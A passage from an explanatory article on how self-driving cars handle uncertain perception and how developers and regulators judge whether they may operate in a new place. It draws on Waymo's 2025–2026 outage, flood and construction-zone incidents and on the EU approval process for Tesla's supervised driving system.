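How strongly the car should react depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and what the reaction costs. If a response would prevent a collision, it's worth making when

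*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*),

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *C* is the cost of responding to a false alarm and *H* is the harm of a collision. Suppose *H* is 1,000, easing off the accelerator costs 0.1 and braking hard costs 5, because the car behind may not stop in time. Easing off is then worthwhile at a probability of 1 in 10,000, but hard braking needs about 1 in 200. The car can therefore start with a cheap response and go further if the evidence gets stronger:

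1. **Slow down.** This gives the sensors more frames and the car more time. Under the earlier assumptions about delay and braking, going from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the stopping distance from 23 metres to 10.
2. **Widen the margins.** The planner leaves more space around the object, in case the box is too small or the object moves. This requires a free lane or enough room to pass.
3. **Ask a remote assistant.** If the car still can't choose a safe path, it sends a request to a person at an operations centre. At Waymo, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), this person doesn't take over the steering but sends advice about the safest action, and the car typically proceeds.
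4. **Stop safely.** If no answer comes or a sensor has failed, the car looks for a place to pull over and stops there, with its hazard lights on.

The car may have to go straight to an emergency stop if a solid obstacle is close ahead. A remote assistant could not help then, because the car would reach the obstacle before the assistant had looked at the images.

Stopping can be dangerous. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, one that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train, and one that stops in front of a fire station may block fire engines. Pulling over also relies on perception, since the car has to find a gap, check for cyclists and recognise where the road ends. If unfamiliar surroundings caused the alarm, they may also prevent the car from finding a safe place to stop.

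Another weakness of remote assistance is that a storm or a power cut can make many cars ask for help at once, and a staff large enough for an average day can't keep up. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars normally sends 500 requests an hour, and 12 assistants can each answer one a minute, or 720 an hour in total. If requests rise to 1,500 an hour, the backlog grows by 780 an hour, and a car that asks for help after the first hour waits about 65 minutes.

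### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, and many of Waymo's roughly 1,000 robotaxis there stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Some stopped in the middle of the junction, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

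Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. During a large power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but before some crossings they sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe. The outage caused a spike in these requests, creating a backlog that delayed the answers, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution early in its deployment, and says it had worked in smaller outages.

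By this account, the main problem lay in a response designed for occasional use rather than in perception, since the cars recognised the dark signals and had a rule for them. Waymo does not say how many cars stopped, how many requests they sent or how long they waited, so outsiders can't check how much of the disruption the backlog explains.

The outage had also disrupted mobile networks. Before Waymo published this explanation, Axios reported that several experts thought the cars had lost contact with the remote assistants. Waymo's account doesn't mention mobile service. Both causes could have contributed, and they need different remedies. More assistants would shorten a queue, but a car without a connection has to be able to clear the junction on its own.

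The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had heard of Waymo cars blocking emergency vehicles and had called the company's chief executive to get them off the road. Waymo suspended its service on Saturday evening, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. Tow truck operators said they spent hours removing cars before service resumed on Sunday afternoon. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Helping each car separately may not clear such a jam, because an assistant has to know which car can move first.

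Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional power outages, so that they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation. A dark signal is much less surprising when the whole district has no power, so this should reduce the number of requests. The cars need a reliable source of outage data and a connection to receive it. Waymo also promised to revise its emergency procedures and extend its training for first responders.

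It's debatable how unusual the situation was. Waymo stressed the scale of the outage, and officials had advised residents to stay at home. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that it was "not an edge case", since California often loses power. Both descriptions can be right. A single dark junction is ordinary, and Waymo's cars had dealt with dark signals before, but hundreds at once put a load on the remote assistants that smaller outages had not.

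The problem extends beyond Waymo and power cuts. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) mentions that at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026, but does not give the cause. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, called the San Francisco outage a preview of what would happen in an earthquake. He proposed that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. A useful drill would involve switching off the traffic lights and the mobile network at the same time and recording how many cars clear the junctions without help.

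## Deciding whether a vehicle may operate in a new place

Suppose a developer has adapted its detector to Bangalore, tested it on labelled local recordings and added a monitor for unfamiliar objects. The developer still has to decide whether the car may carry passengers there, and in many places a regulator has to agree. Both have to decide before the car has encountered everything in the city, so they need to know how much each piece of evidence can rule out.

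| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled local recordings | How often the detector misses or misplaces each kind of object | What the car does after an error |
| Simulation | How the car reacts to many variations of a scene | Whether real sensor data would look the same |
| Closed test track | How the real car handles a staged danger | Dangers that nobody thought to stage |
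| Public roads with a safety driver | How often a person has to intervene | What would have happened without that person |
| Driverless service | Actual rates of crashes and blocked roads | Conditions that have not occurred yet |

Testing a detector on labelled recordings gives results fastest, because detectors miss objects far more often than cars crash. But a miss rate doesn't translate directly into a crash rate, since missing a hand cart at 60 metres may not matter if the detector finds it at 40. Tests with a safety driver measure the whole system, but when the driver intervenes, engineers can't see what the car would have done next. They can rerun the scene in simulation to find out, though an inaccurate simulator can give the wrong answer.

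### The rule of three

If failures occur independently at an average rate of *λ* per kilometre, the chance of driving *n* kilometres without one is e^(−*λn*). A developer with a clean record can work out which failure rates would have made that record unlikely. Setting the chance at 5 per cent gives

e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln(20) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If test cars drive n km without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on their failure rate is about 3/n per km. A team therefore needs 3 million km without a failure to show that the cars fail less than once per million km. Fifty cars that each drive 200 km a day would take 300 days to cover that distance. One failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million km, and two raise it to 6.3 million.

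For a target of one fatal crash per 100 million km, the same fleet would need 82 years. Developers therefore also count more frequent events, such as hard braking or near misses, but must show that these events predict serious crashes.

The kilometres also have to resemble the driving the developer wants to permit. If it rained during 5 per cent of the 3 million km, only 150,000 km were in rain. That rules out failure rates in rain above one per 50,000 km, a limit 20 times weaker than the overall one.

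Failures caused by the surroundings are often not independent. In 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis that could drive into construction zones on freeways. Its filing with the American road safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), lists one such event in Phoenix on 11 April and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. A fleet can drive for weeks without a failure and then have several cars make the same mistake in a day. For such hazards it makes more sense to count separate closures or storms than kilometres. Thirty different closures without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 10 per cent per closure.

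### When mileage from elsewhere counts

A developer's long record in other cities can't rule out frequent failures in a new place where hazards that were rare at home are common. The invented fleet described earlier drove 100 million km at home and met cattle ten times. If it had no failures, the rule of three puts its failure rate at home below one per 33 million km. But ten successful encounters with cattle can't rule out a failure rate of 26 per cent per encounter, because a car that succeeds 74 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding ten times in a row. In the new place, where cars meet cattle every 500 km, that rate would mean a failure every 1,900 km.

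Miles driven in a fleet's home city are useful evidence about situations that the fleet has met often and that look much the same in the new place. A team can check for that similarity by comparing the detector's error rates on frequent events in both places. If the detector misses parked cars no more often in Bangalore than in Phoenix, the Phoenix record is reasonable evidence about parked cars in Bangalore, but not about auto-rickshaws, which the fleet has rarely met in Phoenix.

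The sensors and software also have to be the same. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, rejects a direct comparison between the American and European versions of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) for this reason. Even in one city, the kilometres driven before a model update were driven with a somewhat different system.

A self-driving car can have a good average safety record and still have a serious weakness in rare conditions. In May 2026, Waymo's own data from 170 million driverless miles put its cars at 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). After those miles, a car could still fail to stop at a flooded road.

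### ISO 21448 and unknown hazards

A car can drive into floodwater while all its sensors and computers work as designed. Standards for electronic faults don't cover this, so in 2022 ISO published ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality. The term means the absence of unreasonable risk from the limits of a working system or from foreseeable misuse. A limit can be in perception, such as a detector that misses animals, or in the specification, such as a missing rule for deep water.

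ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system handles them safely:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses a dry, well-lit street | Low sun hides a traffic light from the camera |
| Unknown | An unusual billboard that nobody tested causes no trouble | A kangaroo's hops upset the distance estimate, before anyone has tested kangaroos |

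The developer tries to reduce both known and unknown hazards until the remaining risk is acceptable. For a known hazard, it can improve the system or exclude the condition from the operational design domain (ODD). It has to find an unknown hazard before it can do either, using analysis, varied test drives, simulation and reports from cars in service. Moving to a new city adds unknown hazards, even if the software stays the same.

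The standard leaves it to the developer to set and justify an acceptable risk, and it prescribes no number of kilometres. Nobody can show that the unknown group is empty, but statisticians have a rough way to estimate how quickly a search is still finding new kinds of things, known as the Good–Turing estimate. If *f* kinds of hazard have each occurred exactly once in *n* kilometres, new kinds are appearing at a rate of about

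*f* / *n* per kilometre.

Suppose a team has driven 100,000 km in Bangalore and recorded 40 kinds of hazard, 12 of them only once. It should expect to meet a new kind about every 8,300 km (100,000 divided by 12), which is far too often for driverless service. If ten kinds have occurred only once after 500,000 km, the expected interval rises to 50,000 km. The estimate covers only hazards that somebody notices, so it leaves out a hand cart that both the detector and the safety driver overlook.

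### Opening in stages

Few developers can drive millions of kilometres in a city before they begin a service there, so they usually open it in stages:

1. A person drives while the perception stack runs without controlling the car, and engineers compare its output with local labels.
2. The system drives, with a safety driver ready to take over.
3. Driverless cars carry employees and then passengers in a small area, in good weather and away from fast roads.
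4. The developer adds districts, night driving, rain and faster roads.

Adding one condition at a time helps engineers tell what caused an increase in errors. The rule of three can also guide how quickly to add conditions. After *n* failure-free kilometres, its upper bound on the failure rate corresponds to an average of about three failures in the next *n* kilometres. A developer might accept that risk if a failure means a blocked lane, but not if it means hitting a pedestrian at speed.

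Waymo began its Denver service in September 2026 and was still testing its cars in snow in late November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The company had collected winter data elsewhere for years but evidently still needed more tests. Because the service opened in autumn, Waymo had experience driving on Denver's streets, but almost none of it was in winter.

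A developer sometimes has to return to an earlier stage of deployment. After the construction-zone events in spring, Waymo restricted freeway driving and changed its software to improve recognition of construction zones and give them priority over other hazards. It began resuming freeway trips on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips in every state. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven incidents, but it recalled 4,488 cars and had no permanent remedy by the end of November.

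### Waymo's floods in 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed but kept driving, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, as AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports, but nobody was hurt.

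In the terms of ISO 21448, flooding in San Antonio was probably a known hazard by the time of the incident, although Waymo may not have known how its cars would behave on a faster road. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that the area had two flash flood warnings that day. A press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes* calls the incident the second recent case of a Waymo car struggling with flooding in the city.

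Waymo restricted its fleet the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. On 24 April its safety board decided to recall 3,791 cars, nearly the whole driverless fleet. The defect, according to the filing, is that a car may "slow but not stop" on a faster road after detecting a flooded lane that may be impassable. The restrictions were an interim remedy, and NHTSA told Waymo to describe the permanent one in an amended report.

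The interim remedy failed a month later in Atlanta. On 20 May, heavy rain flooded streets there before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory, Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The company said such alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. One car needed recovery, and Waymo said "a handful" of others got stuck for a time.

The newspaper's videographer, Rachael Knudsen, was riding in a car that got stuck three times:

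- It tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park, where a customer service agent had to reverse it out.
- About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded street at normal speed. It jerked, stopped for five to ten minutes and then got out on its own.
- Under a bridge, it chose the lane with more water, while other cars were getting through in the next lane. An agent had to reverse it again.

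Her usual 20-minute commute took two and a half hours.

Keeping cars away from predicted floods does not help them handle a flood that nobody predicted. The newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond to water from a burst main, which no weather alert would cover, and got no answer. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin for varying periods as more storms arrived.

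On 18 November, downtown San Francisco had 58.7 mm of rain, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had reduced its fleet beforehand and stopped the service shortly after 11 a.m. The mayor said at least five cars were stranded in flooded streets. One passenger said staff took half an hour to move her car remotely to the right-hand lane. Service resumed the next day, but Waymo suspended it again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of forecast storms.

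### Recognition or response

The reports point to different failures in the three cities:

| Place | What the cars did | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | Detected the water, slowed and drove on | Response |
| Atlanta | In one case, entered a flooded street at normal speed | Possibly recognition of the water or its depth |
| San Francisco | Stopped in or near water and blocked junctions | Unclear |

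In San Antonio, the perception stack produced a useful warning, but the car responded too weakly. Perception may have contributed to the failure, because the water's surface doesn't show its depth and the filing doesn't include the system's confidence. But uncertainty about the depth was a reason to stop. With the invented values from the earlier braking example, a 1 in 200 chance that the road was impassable would have justified stopping.

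Knudsen thought her car had not sensed the water ahead. A passenger can't know this, since the car may have detected the water and classified it as shallow. But Waymo later promised to improve its cars' ability to "detect and avoid" flash floods, so it evidently thought detection was worth improving. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars in San Francisco as seemingly unable or unwilling to drive through water. If a car correctly recognises deep water but stops in the middle of a junction, the error is in where it stops rather than in its perception.

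No filing, company statement or press report on these incidents ties them to missing training data. Waymo left the cause field blank in the flood filing, and its interim remedy changed where and when the cars drove. The construction-zone filing lists failing to recognise the zone and giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards as possible reasons. Floods are rare enough that a shortage of examples is plausible. Waymo could test this by replaying the recordings with the correct water depth supplied to the planner. The depth estimate would be at fault if the car then stopped, and the driving rule would be at fault if it still drove on.

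### How the Netherlands approved Tesla's system

European regulators examined Tesla's supervised system before customers could use it. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it on 10 April 2026, after more than a year and a half of tests on RDW's track and on public roads. The car steers, accelerates and brakes. The driver may let go of the wheel but must watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

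The system needed an exemption because it is an end-to-end model. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), a presentation by two RDW officials, explains that engineers can't always bind such a model to the fixed limits in existing rules, and that traditional tests suit it poorly. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation permits exemptions for new technology. The manufacturer must explain why the technology doesn't fit the rules, describe how it keeps the car at least as safe as the rules would, and supply test results that prove it.

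RDW then checks the evidence by auditing the company's safety management, assessing the safety concept and the simulator, and testing the car on a track and on public roads. The road tests include an examination of driving behaviour and are supposed to be statistically relevant, but the presentation gives no required distance or error rate. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the system in service and report to RDW, which also assesses how software updates affect the exemptions.

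### Ice, animals and bends

Nordic officials doubted that Dutch approval of Tesla's system was enough for their own roads. In emails described in Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026), regulators asked whether the system was safe on icy roads. A Finnish official questioned hands-free driving on such roads at 80 km/h and raised the danger of hitting large animals. Norway's road authority warned that a European vote might have to wait if countries did not get satisfactory answers, according to the enthusiast site Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Norway Update* (2026).

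The Finnish regulator, Traficom (2026), published a more detailed assessment in June. Traficom examined what happens if the car suddenly makes a mistake or loses stability on a slippery road. The driver then has to move their hands to a wheel that may be turning and take over while still watching the traffic. Traficom also looked at overtaking on two-way roads where bends and hills block the view, since Tesla warns in its manual that the system does not work optimally on sharply curved roads.

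Traficom nevertheless viewed Tesla's system positively overall. It found that the system often made safer decisions than a human driver and reacted faster in many situations. Tests and experience from other markets also showed that it could cope with difficult weather and drive without lane markings. Tesla's drivers had been testing it in Finland for several years. The assessment doesn't give failure rates on ice or around animals, so outsiders can't judge how far these positive findings apply to Finnish winters.

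Traficom recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November. It wanted drivers to get to know the system before the hardest winter conditions, according to Dawn.fi's *Teslan Avustettu ajo sai luvan Suomen teille* (2026). It also warned that snow, slush or dirt on the cameras can weaken the system or stop it from working. Starting before winter gives drivers some practice, but much of the evidence about how ordinary owners use the system on icy roads will come from their driving after approval.

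### Speeding

Other objections concern what Tesla designed the system to do. In April, Sweden's Transport Administration urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits, according to Vimal (2026), in *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla’s self-driving software*. France's transport minister objected that the car could drive at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone if other traffic did, as Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* reports. More training data from Sweden or France would not answer these objections, but Tesla could answer them by changing a setting, and it partly did. Drivers could originally let the car exceed the detected limit by up to 50 per cent, and after talks with Germany Tesla reduced this to 10 per cent, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*.

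Traficom explained that one justification for the setting was that the system sometimes misreads the speed limit and would otherwise drive too slowly. It also considered what happens when a driver makes the car go unusually fast for its surroundings, and cautioned that a deep-learning system may struggle in situations it was not trained for.

### The dispute over Tesla's safety figures

In November 2024, Tesla sent RDW a link to its safety report and claimed that more use of FSD makes roads safer. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) found several invalid comparisons in the company's figures. According to The Next Web's *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*, some comparisons counted only Tesla crashes severe enough to set off an airbag, while the general statistics included many minor crashes.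 If one crash in five sets off an airbag, a car that crashes as often as the others would appear five times safer.

In September, Tesla published figures claiming 4.1 times fewer accidents with the system than in manual driving, over 100 million km in five European countries between April and August. Clubic notes that no independent body has audited the figures. Drivers may also use the system more on easy roads, which would lower its accident rate even if it drove no better than the drivers themselves.

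The Dutch authorities reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million km with the system "without any relevant incidents", according to TechCentral.ie. If that means no incidents at all, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of one per 8 million km. This rate is for the system and an attentive driver together, and it depends on what counts as relevant. All those kilometres were driven between April and June. Neither set of figures covers a winter, so neither can be used to answer the Nordic questions about ice.

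The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, argued that no public evidence showed a benefit beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026) reports that in June the group asked governments to wait for evidence from Dutch roads and an open debate.

### The European vote

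A committee of national experts has to decide whether the approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system will apply in all 27 EU member states. It discussed the system in June and October without voting. ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026) reports that the next meeting moved from 1 to 15 December 2026, and for the first time the agenda mentions a possible vote.

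Approval requires votes from at least 15 states with 65 per cent of the EU's population. By late November, 12 states with 28.6 per cent of the population had allowed the system nationally, according to the enthusiast site Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). If those states, Germany and France all voted in favour, Tesla would have 14 states with 62.4 per cent and would still need one more. Germany has promised its support. France has said it will not authorise the system as it stands, according to TechCentral.ie, although Tesla Mag reports that the French government has not announced how it will vote. The Danish road authority expects a rejection to end the Dutch approval after six months, along with all the national approvals based on it.

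### Local proof under the two systems

The American and European cases differ in who has to prove what, and when. They also involve different products. A Tesla driver is supposed to catch the system's errors, whereas a Waymo car has to handle its own errors, alone or with remote help.

| | Waymo in the United States | Tesla in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Before customers use it | The company certifies its own vehicles | An authority tests the system and approves it |
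| Proof for a new place | No approval test by the federal regulator in each city | Tests for the first country, which others may accept or question |
| After approval or launch | Federal recalls and state restrictions | Monitoring in service and checks on updates |
| Response to a local problem | Waymo or a state can withdraw a road type, area or weather condition | A country can withhold recognition until the EU decides |

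Under the American system, the flood problem was found only after a car had entered the water. Waymo then had to file a recall report, which made some of the details public. The European system forced Tesla to answer questions in advance and led it to change its speed settings, but it can also let evidence from Dutch roads support approval in Finland. A vote in favour would make the approval valid across the EU without a separate pass mark for ice, mountain roads or large animals. France has arranged the clearest local check, in which engineers from the testing body UTAC are evaluating two Teslas themselves instead of relying only on the company's data.

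Neither system requires developers to publish their perception accuracy for each new place. A regulator could ask for those figures long before anyone had driven 3 million km. For every important item on the gap list, the developer would report how many separate encounters its local test contained, how many the vehicle got wrong, and at what distance it recognised the hazard. Three hundred encounters with auto-rickshaws and no misses would put the miss rate below 1 per cent. If a Finnish test contained no moose and only two icy days, the regulator would know that the evidence did not yet support permission to drive on icy roads or where moose are common.
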